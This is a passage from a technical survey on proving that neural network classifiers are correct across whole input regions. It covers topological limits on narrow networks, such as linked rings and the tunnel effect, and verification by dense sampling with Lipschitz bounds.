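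The same architecture also contains a stable network that is right on all the data, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. Both have zero loss on the data, so training that uses only this loss cannot distinguish them, though this doesn't show that training tends to find the unstable one. Bastounis and colleagues also point out that forcing the score to change slowly with the input doesn't help by itself, because shrinking every score slows its change without altering its sign. However, in their example the score at a corner is exactly zero before the threshold, so requiring a minimum score at the data points and limiting how fast the score changes would together exclude that network.

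The stable half of this result fits with Liu and Yang's criterion. Under that criterion, if two bounded classes have a gap between them, some finite ReLU network separates them with positive margin. The network's output can change only at a limited rate, so every point within some fixed distance of a class gets that class's label.

Bastounis and colleagues suggest training on slightly moved copies of the data as a possible remedy, but checking all the moves around a point can take too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. Stability at every sampled point also doesn't guarantee stability at new points. In 20 dimensions, there is a distribution for which the stable network has a one in 2.1 million chance of being unstable at a new point. A million sampled points would all look stable 62% of the time. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising this risk takes data sets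 exponentially large in $n$.

### Training that gets whole curves right

A tester who knows how a network was trained has to rule out only the networks that this method could produce. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, study a case in which each class is a curve on a sphere. A deep ReLU network trains on a finite random sample from the two curves and has to end up right at every point of both. They prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, achieves this with high probability if a certain equation has a small enough solution. They could construct a solution only for one simple pair of curves. (They call the solution a "certificate", but it isn't a set of examples.)

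Wang, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, constructed solutions for a broad class of smooth closed curves. The curves must not cross each other or themselves, and no two points may be more than 90 degrees apart on the sphere. Their argument has four main steps:

1. In a very wide network, training changes the weights very little. The effect that training on one point has on the output at another is then almost constant throughout training. The function that describes this effect is the *neural tangent kernel*.
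2. Each training step therefore subtracts a nearly fixed linear function of the current error. The small solution guarantees that the initial error is of a kind that this removes quickly.
3. In a deep network, the kernel is concentrated on pairs of points that are close together. Training on one curve then has little effect on the other.
4. With enough width and enough samples, the real training process stays close to this idealised one along the whole of both curves, including between the samples.

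The required network depth $L$ grows exponentially with the curves' length times their maximum curvature. It also grows as a power of one over the gap between the curves, provided that the number of places where a curve comes back close to itself stays bounded. The gap includes the distance between parts of the same curve at those places. The theorem requires at least $L^{10}$ samples and, up to constants and logarithms, a width of $L^{99}$. Even if a depth of 10 were enough, that would mean ten billion samples and a width of about $10^{99}$, so no real network meets the conditions. Wang and colleagues call these rates far from optimal.

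The restriction to one training method, in very wide networks, replaces the small hypothesis class used for thresholds. Buchanan and colleagues show that during such training the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change, grows only polynomially with depth. An error as thin as the strip therefore can't fit between samples that are close enough together. The samples must also reach every part of both curves, and the requirements become stricter as the lowest sampling density falls. With any amount of resources, the theorem still allows a small probability $\delta$ of failure due to unlucky starting weights or an unlucky sample.

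Curves have only one dimension. Wang and colleagues believe their approach extends to surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes, but they expect the required network to grow at least exponentially with the dimension. They cite estimates of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### Random layers that separate whole classes

Liu and Yang prove a result for classes of any dimension, using a network with two hidden ReLU layers whose random weights stay fixed, so only the output weights can be adjusted. Each class is a finite union of closed convex pieces, which can be unbounded. If the pieces of opposite classes are a positive distance apart and satisfy a condition on directions, then with high probability some choice of output weights separates the two whole classes with positive margin.

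The directions from points of one piece to points of an opposite piece, together with their limits, form a cone, and the condition is that this cone must not contain a complete straight line. Bounded pieces with a gap between them always satisfy this. The gap and the cone condition make separation possible, and enough width makes a random draw likely to achieve it. With the other quantities fixed, the sufficient width of each layer grows at most in proportion to the dimension that the cones span. The earlier bounds that Liu and Yang list for ReLU layers and bounded classes could grow exponentially in at least one layer. However, Liu and Yang's own sufficient widths can still grow exponentially as the gap shrinks relative to the distance of the pieces from the origin.

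In Liu and Yang's experiments, the inputs had 1,024 dimensions and each class consisted of two flat ellipsoidal pieces, placed so that no hyperplane could separate the classes. For thin pieces, layers of 16 and 24 units were enough in at least 190 of 200 trials. For wider pieces, reaching that success rate took up to 56 and 256 units. They checked each success by computing bounds on the output over every whole piece, so the successful networks classified all of the infinitely many points in the pieces correctly. The theorem shows only that suitable output weights exist, and fitting to a finite sample could produce different ones.

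Random layers can fail even when there is a gap between the classes. Liu and Yang give an example with three horizontal strips in the plane that start at $x = 0$ and extend infinitely to the right. The positive class is the two strips with $y$ between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1, and the negative class is the strip with $y$ between −1/2 and 1/2. The gap is 1/2 on both sides, but random ReLU layers fail with probability 1, regardless of their number, their width, or the output weights chosen afterwards.

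Far enough to the right, the horizontal coordinate dominates each unit's input, so each unit is either on across all three strips or off across all three. The network is then affine there (a linear function plus a constant), so its output at height 0 is the average of its outputs at heights 1 and −1. If those two outputs are positive, as they should be, the output at height 0 is wrongly positive too. Two units with chosen weights can classify all three strips correctly, because $\text{ReLU}(y) + \text{ReLU}(-y) - 3/4$ is at least 1/4 on the outer strips and at most −1/4 on the middle one. But these units give the horizontal coordinate a weight of exactly zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of producing that weight.

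## Networks that must make errors on nested or linked classes

Liu and Yang's criterion implies that for any two bounded classes with a gap between them, there is a finite ReLU network that separates them. That network may need wider layers than a given design has. For certain pairs of classes, every network of a given width misclassifies at least one point, regardless of its weights or depth. If such a network gets a perfect score, the evaluation set contains none of the points it misclassifies.

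### Two units per layer

Suppose every layer of a network has two units. Each layer then maps a plane to a plane, and the output compares two scores that are linear in the last layer's values, so the network's final decision is a straight line through the last plane. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah considers what such a network can do to the disc and the ring:

- If a layer's weight matrix is invertible and its activation function (the fixed function that each unit applies) is tanh or similar, the layer stretches and squeezes the plane but never tears or folds it. The ring still surrounds the disc.
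- If the weight matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point. Because the ring surrounds the disc, some points of the two classes land on the same spot, and no later layer can tell them apart.

No straight line separates the disc from a ring that surrounds it, so the network mislabels some point of the region. Olah trained a network of this kind with one hidden layer, and it ended at 80% accuracy. His proof doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't invertible because it sends every negative value to zero.

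The argument gives no lower limit on the error rate. Olah expected networks to pull the classes apart and stretch the tangled part as thin as possible, which he thought could bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

### Classes in separate pieces

A *decision region* is the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that in some narrow networks every decision region is connected, meaning that a path inside it joins any two of its points. Their theorem has these conditions:

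- The first hidden layer has at most as many units as the input has dimensions, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The hidden layers' weight matrices have full rank.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the values that lead to a given label form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. Reversing the activation keeps this set connected because the inverse function is continuous. Reversing the weights also keeps it connected because this at most extends the set indefinitely along directions that the layer discarded.

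This theorem alone doesn't rule out a correct classifier for the disc and the ring, since each is connected. But suppose class A also included a second ring, between radii 4/3 and 5/3. The set labelled A would have to connect the disc to this outer ring, and every path between them crosses class B.

In more dimensions, a connected decision region may be able to go around the other class. Nguyen and colleagues rotated one handwritten digit 1 to make two classes of 2,000 images each. One class had rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the other had rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. A leaky ReLU network with 784 hidden units, the same as the number of pixels, made no training errors. By the theorem, its decision region for the strongly rotated class had to connect the left-leaning digits to the right-leaning ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a connecting path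 made of two straight segments that meet at a slightly altered upright digit. They divided each segment into 10,000 steps, and the network labelled the images "strongly rotated" with high confidence, although many look upright.

Whether these are errors depends on the region. The images on the path aren't exact rotations of the original digit, so if the region contains only exact rotations, the network could classify all of it correctly. The theorem also doesn't hold for ReLU networks. Nguyen and colleagues describe one with two inputs and two units in each hidden layer whose decision region for one class has two separate pieces.

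### Why narrow networks cannot unlink two rings

Ren and Lim prove a result that does cover ReLU and holds in any number of dimensions. Their main example is the Hopf link, two circles in three-dimensional space that pass through each other like links of a chain. One consists of the points $(\cos t, \sin t, 0)$ and the other of the points $(1 + \cos s, 0, \sin s)$. The gap between them is wide, since every point of one circle is at distance 1 from the other.

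The *linking number* measures how two closed curves are intertwined. When each curve is given a direction and both are drawn on a flat page, every crossing between them counts as +1 or −1 depending on the directions, and the linking number is half the total. It is +1 or −1 for the Hopf link and 0 for two circles lying apart. It doesn't change when the curves move or deform continuously, as long as they never touch each other.

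The definition extends to closed shapes of dimensions $m$ and $n$ in a space of dimension $d = m + n + 1$. For a point and a closed curve in the plane, the linking number is the number of times the curve winds around the point. The centre of the disc is therefore linked with any circle around it in the ring.

A network whose output compares linear scores is right on both curves only if its last hidden layer puts them on opposite sides of a plane. Each curve could then shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number would be 0. The hidden layers must therefore change the linking number from ±1 to 0 without letting the curves touch. Ren and Lim show that no network of width $d$ can do this in $d$ dimensions if its activations are *monotonic*, meaning that they never change between rising and falling. Each layer consists of an affine map followed by an activation,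 which leaves three cases:

1. *An invertible affine map.* It deforms the whole space reversibly, so the linking number can at most change sign.
2. *A monotonic activation.* Move every coordinate in a straight line from its old value to its new one. If a point starts with a smaller coordinate than another, a rising activation can't put it ahead, so the coordinates stay in order until the last moment. Points on different curves can't meet before then. Either the curves touch at the end or the linking number is unchanged. A falling activation only adds a reflection, which can change the sign.
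3. *An affine map that isn't invertible.* It erases at least one direction. Suppose that the images of the curves didn't touch. Sliding one curve far away along the erased direction wouldn't change its image, so it couldn't touch the other curve on the way. At the end the curves would lie apart with linking number 0, although they never touched, which is impossible. The images must therefore touch.

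If two points from different classes have the same values in some layer, they have the same values in every later layer and get the same label, so the network misclassifies one of them. If this never happens, the linking number is still ±1 at the end and no plane separates the curves. Extra layers don't help, because the same three cases apply to each one.

Two points with coordinates −1 and 1/2 show why step 2 needs a monotonic activation. ReLU moves the first point to 0, so it never reaches the second. The absolute value moves the first point to 1, passing the second on the way, so one curve can cross the other during the move even though they don't touch at the end.

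Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks based on topological degree theory*, reaches a similar conclusion but treats ReLU differently. He lets each negative coordinate decay towards zero over infinite time. At any finite time this process is reversible, so it can't merge two distinct points, and linked sets can touch only in the limit. Yang's formal definition requires that moving for two successive periods has the same result as moving for their combined length. He breaks this rule when he compresses infinite time into a unit interval, but the argument doesn't depend on the rule.

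### Finite samples have no linking number

The theorem is about whole curves. A finite set of points from two curves has no linking number, because other points can pass through the gaps. With enough layers, a ReLU network of width 3 can fit any finite sample from the two rings. Its first layer projects the space onto a line that keeps all the sample points distinct, as almost every line does. Hanin and Sellke, whose result Ren and Lim cite, showed that ReLU networks of width $d+1$ can approximate any continuous function on a bounded part of $d$-dimensional space, so width 2 is enough for a line. The remaining layers can therefore produce a score that is positive at every sampled point of one ring and negative at every sampled point of the other.

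This network misclassifies points between the samples because the projection makes the rings overlap. Building it requires knowing the evaluation points in advance. A network trained without them may also get a perfect score, because the theorem sets no lower limit on its error rate.

### How trained networks did on linked rings

Ren and Lim thickened the two circles into solid rings and sampled 3,000 points from each. They trained networks of width 3 on 80% of these points and tested them on the other 1,200. At each of twelve depths from 3 to 20 layers, they trained 30 networks with ReLU and 30 with GELU, a smooth activation that is not monotonic because it dips slightly below zero before it rises. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 1,200 points.

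| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

None of the 360 ReLU networks exceeded 92.8% accuracy, which is about 86 errors in 1,200 points. Ren and Lim take this as the predicted ceiling, but the theorem implies only that each network misclassifies at least one point in the region, and a network built for these 1,200 points could classify them all correctly. The 93% ceiling must therefore also depend on which networks training tends to produce. The best GELU networks with 3 or 16 layers reached about the same accuracy, although the theorem doesn't limit them.

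Ren and Lim also tested *residual networks*, or ResNets, in which a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. With ReLU and 3 to 8 blocks, the best ResNet at each depth reached 100%, and the means ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%. Plain ReLU networks in the same comparison reached at most 92.3%.

The scores of 100% come from a sample of 1,200 points. One error would have shown as 99.9%, so these networks made none, but each is the best of 30. Correcting for that selection raises the 95% upper limit on the error rate from 0.25% to 0.53%. Training also ran for up to 800 passes through the data, with early stopping. Ren and Lim describe only a training part and a validation part, with no separate test set, and they don't state which score decided when to stop. If it was the score on the 1,200 points, there could be as many as $30 \times 800$ candidates, which gives a limit of 1.1%.

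They also tracked the smallest distance between the two classes through the layers, using 200 points per class and the best run of each type of network. The distance started at 0.83. In the ReLU network, it fell to 0.06 after the first layer and to 0.00 after the second, and stayed there. In the GELU network, it fell to 0.11 and then grew to 1.41. In a ReLU network with skip connections, it fell to 0.38 and then grew to 3.73.

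This fits the theory that the ReLU network must make the classes touch or leave them linked. The smallest distance between sampled points can be larger than the distance between the whole curves, but never smaller. On a circle of radius 1, 200 evenly spaced points are about 0.03 apart, and a layer may stretch these gaps. The distance of 0.11 in the GELU network therefore does not prove that the curves stayed apart. The linking numbers that Ren and Lim computed for the ReLU network's first layers, 0.50 and 0.18, are not meaningful either, because a linking number is always an integer. They attribute these values to numerical artefacts of curves that nearly touch.

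### The forced error in more dimensions

In five dimensions, two ordinary spherical surfaces can be linked without touching. Ren and Lim trained 100 networks of each type, with width 5 and depth 5, on thickened versions of such a pair. The best plain ReLU network reached 98.6% accuracy, much closer to a perfect score than in three dimensions.

Their explanation is that a network can confine its errors to a small patch where the shapes interlock. In $d$ dimensions, a patch of size $\varepsilon$ takes up a share of the volume that scales as $\varepsilon^d$, so going from three to five dimensions multiplies the error rate by $\varepsilon^2$. The drop from roughly 10% to roughly 1% suggests that $\varepsilon$ is about 0.3.

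Ren and Lim don't extend this estimate to a single linked pair in seven dimensions. Another tenfold drop would leave an error rate of about 0.1%, and a set of 1,200 random points would then contain no errors 30% of the time. The exact error rates of the best runs, 7.2% and 1.4%, imply a slower decline, to about 0.27% in seven dimensions, and 1,200 points would then contain no errors only 4% of the time. In nine dimensions, the chance of finding no errors would be 89% with the tenfold drops and 53% with the slower decline.

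The evidence for this scaling is weak. In five dimensions, the best GELU network reached 98.8% accuracy, and the best network with Swish, another non-monotonic activation, reached 97.0%. The theorem applies to neither, so the ReLU network's 1.4% error may be partly a failure of training. The only runs in seven dimensions used ten separate copies of the linked pair, which gave the network ten places to make errors. The best of 15 ReLU networks of width 7 reached 93.1% in those runs, compared with 87.9% for ten copies in five dimensions. The error rate therefore fell from 12.1% to 6.9%, far less than tenfold.

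### The tunnel effect

In the plane, the forced error often looks like the strip that crosses the ring. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer call this the *tunnel effect* in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026). They trained a network with two units per layer on a data set in which one class surrounds the other. The region it assigned to the inner class included a tunnel leading out through the outer class.

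They trace the tunnel to a lack of *critical points*, points where the output's gradient with respect to the input is zero. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of matrices, one for each step of the network. The product is never zero if every layer has two units, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation's slope is never zero, as with tanh. The output then has no highest point anywhere in the plane.

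For the disc and the ring, let $g$ be the score for class A (the disc) minus the score for class B (the ring). Any circle around the origin that lies inside the ring encloses the disc. On the circle and its interior together, $g$ has a maximum, which must lie on the circle because a maximum in the interior would be a critical point, and $g$ has none. So $g$ is higher at that point than anywhere in the disc. If the network classifies even one point of the disc correctly, it therefore misclassifies at least one point at every radius in the ring, and the score difference in favour of the wrong class there is larger than the margin at any point of the disc.

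Kuehn and colleagues also prove that functions without critical points can't approximate every continuous function. Their example is the squared distance from a given point, which has its minimum at that point. On a suitable bounded set, every function without critical points differs from this squared distance somewhere by at least a fixed positive amount.

Skip connections can remove the tunnel, but not at every strength. Kuehn and colleagues write a layer's output as $\varepsilon h + \delta f(h)$, where $h$ is the input, $f$ is the learned part, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are fixed weights. For a layer with one unit, the slope is $\varepsilon + \delta f'(h)$, which is zero only where $f'(h) = -\varepsilon/\delta$. For example, if $f(h) = -\tanh h$, the slope of $f$ lies between −1 and 0. The layer's output then always increases with $h$ when $\delta/\varepsilon$ is below 1, but at a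 ratio of 2 it changes direction at $h \approx \pm 0.88$.

Networks no wider than their input provably have no critical points if $\delta/\varepsilon$ is below $1/K$ or above $1/k$, where $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ and $k$ is a lower limit on how fast $f$ changes. Between these values, critical points are possible. The theory assumes smooth activations such as tanh and excludes ReLU. In experiments with ResNets of width 2, the tunnel typically didn't appear when training started from weights of standard size, but it did when the starting weights were closer to zero.

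### Removing the obstruction

One more unit is enough to separate the disc from the ring. A network can add the outputs of three ReLU units whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. At distance $r$ from the origin, the sum lies between $0.866r$ and $r$. It is at most 0.334 on the disc and at least 0.577 on the ring, so a threshold of 0.45 classifies the whole region correctly.

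A network of width 2 can also separate the disc from the ring if it can fold the plane. Ren and Lim contrast ReLU, which only bends a line, with the absolute value, which reflects one half of the line onto the other. The quantity $|x_1| + |x_2|$ is at most 0.472 on the disc and at least 0.666 on the ring. A ResNet can compute the absolute value with ReLU units because $|x| = x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$.

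The Hopf link also comes apart by folding. Ren and Lim start with the circles $(\cos t, \sin t, 0)$ and $(0, 1 + \cos s, \sin s)$ and proceed as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of the second coordinate. This folds the first circle in half and leaves the other unchanged, since $1 + \cos s$ is never negative.
2. Replace the second coordinate $y$ by $1 - y$.
3. Take the absolute value of all three coordinates.

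The circles are now the curves $(|\cos t|, 1 - |\sin t|, 0)$ and $(0, |\cos s|, |\sin s|)$. Subtracting the first coordinate from the sum of the other two gives at most 0 on the first curve and at least 1 on the second, so a plane separates them.

Ren and Lim show that GELU, Swish and a simple form of attention can produce similar folds. With monotonic activations, a network of width $d+1$ can separate any disjoint closed and bounded classes in $d$ dimensions. This wider network can send each class to its own interval on a line, so it doesn't need to unlink the classes in the original space.

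These changes guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. With ten linked pairs in seven dimensions, plain ReLU networks of width 8, the smallest width without the obstruction, averaged 86.7%, slightly below the 87.9% for width 7. The average reached 95.4% at width 14 and 98.8% at width 21, and the narrowest network to score 100.0% had width 35. With 50 linked pairs in five dimensions, the best ReLU network with skip connections reached 80.9%, barely above the 80.2% of the best one without them.

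### Linked classes in photographs

Ren and Lim also looked for linking in CIFAR-10. They reduced each picture to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then connected neighbouring pictures of each class into loops and computed linking numbers between loops of different classes. They did this eleven times with different random alterations of the pictures, and 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were linked in more than 70% of the runs.

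Networks without skip connections seemed to have more trouble with linked pairs. On deer and dogs, which were linked in 91% of the runs, three non-monotonic activations scored between 90.1% and 90.8%, while four monotonic ones scored between 87.4% and 89.6%. On frogs and ships, which were linked in 18% of the runs, the best scores of the two groups differed by 0.1 points. Skip connections removed the difference on deer and dogs. Across all 45 pairs, classes that were linked more often also tended to be confused more often, with a correlation of about 0.48.

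Ren and Lim call this evidence correlational, and deer and dogs also look more alike than frogs and ships do. Links are also easy to find in three-dimensional projections. Twenty random projections each showed links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, while a projection onto principal components showed them in 21. The original pictures have 3,072 dimensions, but if each class had 26 dimensions, the estimate for CIFAR-10 that Wang and colleagues cite, two classes could have a non-zero linking number only in a space of at most 53 dimensions.

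## Checking a region by dense sampling

The theorems about narrow networks show that the region contains an error, but they don't locate it. In *dense verification*, a tester who can work out the correct label of any point looks for errors by testing far more points than the evaluation set holds or by spreading them more evenly. This can find errors, but to prove that there are none, the tester also has to know how fast the classifier's scores can change between tested points.

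### The procedure

1. Specify the region with a rule that gives the correct label of any point, or excludes the point from the region. For the disc and the ring, the rule needs only the point's distance from the origin.
2. Choose the test points: a regular grid, random points, or a sequence designed to fill gaps.
3. Run the classifier on every test point in the region. Record each error, the smallest margin and where it occurs.
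4. Add points where the margins are small.
5. Repeat the whole test at a higher density.

The first step is impossible for tasks such as image recognition, where only data define the right answer. People who test image classifiers therefore usually use only inputs whose labels they know, such as slightly rotated copies of a labelled digit.

A single error in step 3 disproves regional separation. If there are no errors, it is still informative to see how the smallest margin changes as the sampling density rises. For the perfect classifier of the disc and the ring, the smallest margin levels off at 1/3. If it keeps falling, it may eventually drop below zero, but it also falls towards zero for a correct classifier when the classes touch.

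Refining only where margins are small can put the new points in the wrong place. The perfect classifier's margins are smallest at the disc's edge and the ring's inner edge. If a copy of it wrongly returned A on a tiny island near the ring's outer edge but scored every other point the same, step 4 would add no points near the island, a case step 5 is meant to handle.

Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, used a more elaborate form of refinement to test control systems, such as those of aircraft. They trained a statistical model on the simulations run so far to predict which operating conditions are safe, then simulated the conditions that they expected to change this model the most. This reduces the number of computationally intensive simulations needed. However, they had to assume that some "sufficiently-fine" finite set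 of conditions is an acceptable substitute for the infinite set, and sampling alone can't justify that assumption.

### What each choice of points can miss

The square that encloses the disc and the ring has sides of length 2. We can divide it into 100 by 100 equal cells and test the centre of each. *Making good grids*, a paper from robot motion planning, calls this layout a Sukharev grid. No other layout of 10,000 points leaves smaller gaps if the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate.

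This grid misses the faulty strip because its rows lie at heights of ±0.01, ±0.03 and so on, while the strip runs along the horizontal axis between heights −0.005 and 0.005. Of 10,000 random points in the square, about eight would land on the part of the ring that the strip covers, and the chance that all would miss it is 0.02%.

A finer square grid, with a spacing of at most $0.005 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.007, is certain to hit the strip wherever it lies and whichever way it runs. A strip 0.01 wide contains discs of radius 0.005. The points farthest from the grid are midway between four neighbouring grid points, at a distance of $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the spacing, so no disc of that radius fits between the grid points. This grid takes 283 points per side, or about 80,000 over the square, of which about 42,000 fall in the disc or the ring. If the tester knew that the strip was parallel to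 the grid, a spacing of 0.01 and 40,000 points would be enough.

About 1,570 random points in the ring are enough for a 95% chance of hitting the same strip, far fewer than the grid uses. However, the chance that random points hit an error set depends on its area, while a grid is certain to hit any error set that is thick enough relative to the grid spacing. If the error set were a disc of radius 0.005, 80,000 random points in the square would miss it 21% of the time, while the grid would always hit it.

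In many dimensions, a grid can miss large errors. A grid with four points per axis in a ten-dimensional cube has 1,048,576 points, but each coordinate takes only four values. A classifier could be wrong throughout the slab between two neighbouring values of one coordinate, nearly a quarter of the cube, and still get every grid point right. A few dozen random points would almost certainly include some in that slab.

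Low-discrepancy sequences combine some advantages of both. In every box with sides parallel to the axes, they place a share of the points close to the box's share of the volume. The simplest, the van der Corput sequence, is made by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, reversing the digits, and putting them after the binary point. It begins 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. The Halton sequence extends this to several dimensions by using a different number base for each coordinate, and *Low-discrepancy sampling methods* describes the result as a reasonable replacement for random samples in many applications.

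A sequence like this is also easier to extend than a grid. Halving a grid's spacing multiplies the number of points by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the larger gaps remain until the new grid is nearly complete. *Dispersion bounds* (LaValle, 2020) gives a constant of 3/2 for a grid on a line that the tester refines in stages, so after $k$ points some point of the line can still be about $1.5/k$ from the nearest tested one. With a completed grid of $k$ points, the largest such distance is $0.5/k$.

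### When sampling becomes a proof

The *covering radius* of a set of test points is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest test point. The test hits every error set that contains a ball of radius greater than the covering radius, but thinner error sets can still fit between the points. To rule those out, the tester needs a limit on how fast the margin can change.

Suppose the margin within each class has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that it differs by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points of the class. Suppose also that every point of the region is within distance $r$ of a tested point of its own class, and that every tested margin is greater than $Lr$. Then the classifier makes no errors anywhere in the region:

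1. Take any point $x$ of the region, and a tested point $t$ of the same class within distance $r$ of it.
2. Between $t$ and $x$, the margin falls by at most $Lr$.
3. The margin at $t$ is greater than $Lr$, so the margin at $x$ is greater than zero and its label is correct.

The tested point has to belong to the same class because the margin at $x$ compares the score of $x$'s class with the scores of the others. For example, the grid point nearest to a point just inside the disc's edge may lie in the empty band, so a tester who skips the band needs extra points along the edge.

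For the perfect classifier of the disc and the ring, the margin changes by 2 per unit of distance from the origin, so $L = 2$. The smallest margin is 1/3, so any covering radius below 1/6 is enough. This takes 47 points: one at the centre and 7, 18 and 21 evenly spaced on circles of radius 1/4, 3/4 and 11/12. If $L$ is known, testing these points is enough to prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the disc and the ring.

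The rule doesn't apply to the classifier with the strip if its margin jumps from above 1/3 to below zero at the strip's edge, because no finite $L$ allows a jump. Suppose instead that the margin falls steadily from 1/3 at the edge to below zero on the centre line, 0.005 away. Then $L$ is above 67 and the rule requires a covering radius below 0.005, which is small enough that a grid is certain to hit the strip. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for models of continuous environments written as program code. In its example, the guarantee doesn't cover a wall because the behaviour there is not Lipschitz.

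### The cost in many dimensions

Let the region be the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, with a single correct label. Suppose $L = 10$ and the smallest tested margin is 0.1, so the covering radius must be below 0.01. A grid with $n$ points per axis, each at the centre of its cell, has a covering radius of half a cell's diagonal, or $\sqrt{d}/(2n)$. The tester therefore needs more than $50\sqrt{d}$ points per axis, or about $(50\sqrt{d})^d$ points in total.

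| Dimensions | Grid | Random points, roughly | Minimum for any arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5,000 | 33,000 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 650,000 | 4.9 million | 240,000 |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |

Checking the ten-dimensional grid would take about 300,000 years at a billion tests per second. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of grid points has 2,467 digits.

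No arrangement of the points avoids this growth. Balls of radius 0.01 around the tested points must cover the cube, so their combined volume must be at least 1. This gives the minimum in the last column. More generally, Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, note that the covering radius of $N$ points in a $d$-dimensional set can't shrink faster than $N^{-1/d}$. They prove that the covering radius of random points is larger than this by a factor of about $(\log N)^{1/d}$, because some gaps remain by chance. The column for random points uses their formula for the cube, which is exact only in the limit of many points.

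The formula gives the average covering radius, so a single random sample may leave a larger gap. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* gives a simple bound for this case. If the region is split into $K$ cells of equal volume, $M$ uniform random points leave at least one cell empty with probability at most $K(1-1/K)^M$. Splitting the unit square into about 20,000 square cells gives each a diagonal just under 0.01, and 260,000 random points then bring the bound down to 5%. In two dimensions, it is usually easier to draw fewer points and calculate their covering radius.

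This calculation assumes that the tester knows the region. If the region is known only through random examples, such as photographs, the tester can't measure the distance to parts that no example has reached. Reznikov and Saff describe a region made of the interval from 0 to 1 and the single point 2. Uniform random points from the interval never include 2, so the covering radius stays at 1 or more, however many points there are. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, avoids this problem by assuming a minimum probability for every small ball around a point of the region. The tester can't verify this minimum from the data. Without it, Choi bounds only the probability of points far from a fitted surface, which is a claim about an error rate, not the whole region.

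Larger margins considerably reduce the number of test points needed. If a tested point has margin $m$, every point of its class within distance $m/L$ is also classified correctly. With $L = 10$, a margin of 1 covers a ball of radius 0.1, which in ten dimensions has $10^{10}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.01. A tester who knows $L$ can start with large cells, accept each cell whose centre has a large enough margin, and split only the others. This version of refinement is safe because every accepted cell has been proved correct.

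### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A valid $L$ usually comes from the network's weights, because the test results cannot establish one. It may be much larger than the smallest valid constant. If it is ten times too large, the covering radius must be ten times smaller and the grid needs $10^d$ times as many points, for a total of 500,000 in two dimensions, 650 million in three and $10^{32}$ in ten.

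Another option is to build the limit on $L$ into the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 18 small networks with two to four inputs whose design guarantees $L = 1$. To create test cases with a false bound on the output, the paper used 10 million random inputs from a box with sides of 0.2. The largest output found was a lower bound on the true maximum, because the output could be higher between samples. The guarantee would also give an upper bound if every point in the box were within a known distance of a sample. With four inputs, a grid of $56^4$, or 9.8 million, points has a covering radius of about 0.0036, so the true maximum could exceed the largest output on the grid by at most 0.0036.

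Estimating $L$ from the samples, by taking the steepest change in margin between any two tested points of a class, gives a lower bound on $L$, but the proof needs an upper bound. For example, the grid of 10,000 points that misses the strip also misses the steep change in margin that would have revealed the error. At every grid point, the faulty classifier has exactly the same scores as the perfect one, so the estimate is at most 2. The smallest tested margin is above 1/3, so any covering radius below 1/6 seems to be enough, and the grid's radius is well below that. The test therefore appears to prove that the classifier makes no errors, although it mislabels every point in the strip.

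Better sampling makes such estimates more accurate, but they still aren't bounds. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) recommends drawing more samples where the slope varies most, and reports an improvement over some established methods. It also notes that with poorly chosen settings, the sampling may take a long time to reach the part of the input space that matters.

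### Searching for the worst point

A tester can prove that a region contains no errors by finding the smallest margin in it and checking that this margin is positive. The tester then doesn't need to cover the region with samples, but it is hard to be sure that the search has found the smallest margin.

Chung, Sompolinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Data Manifolds with a Cutting Plane Method*, used this idea to train a classifier on infinitely many points. Their classes consist of *manifolds*, smooth sets such as all the views of one object, and every point of a manifold has the same label $y$, which is 1 or −1. They look for a weight vector $w$ for which $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is at least 1 at every point $x$ of every manifold, where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$. The shortest such $w$ gives the hyperplane that stays farthest from the manifolds.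 The method works in rounds:

1. Start with at least one point from each manifold.
2. Find the shortest $w$ that meets the condition at all the points collected so far.
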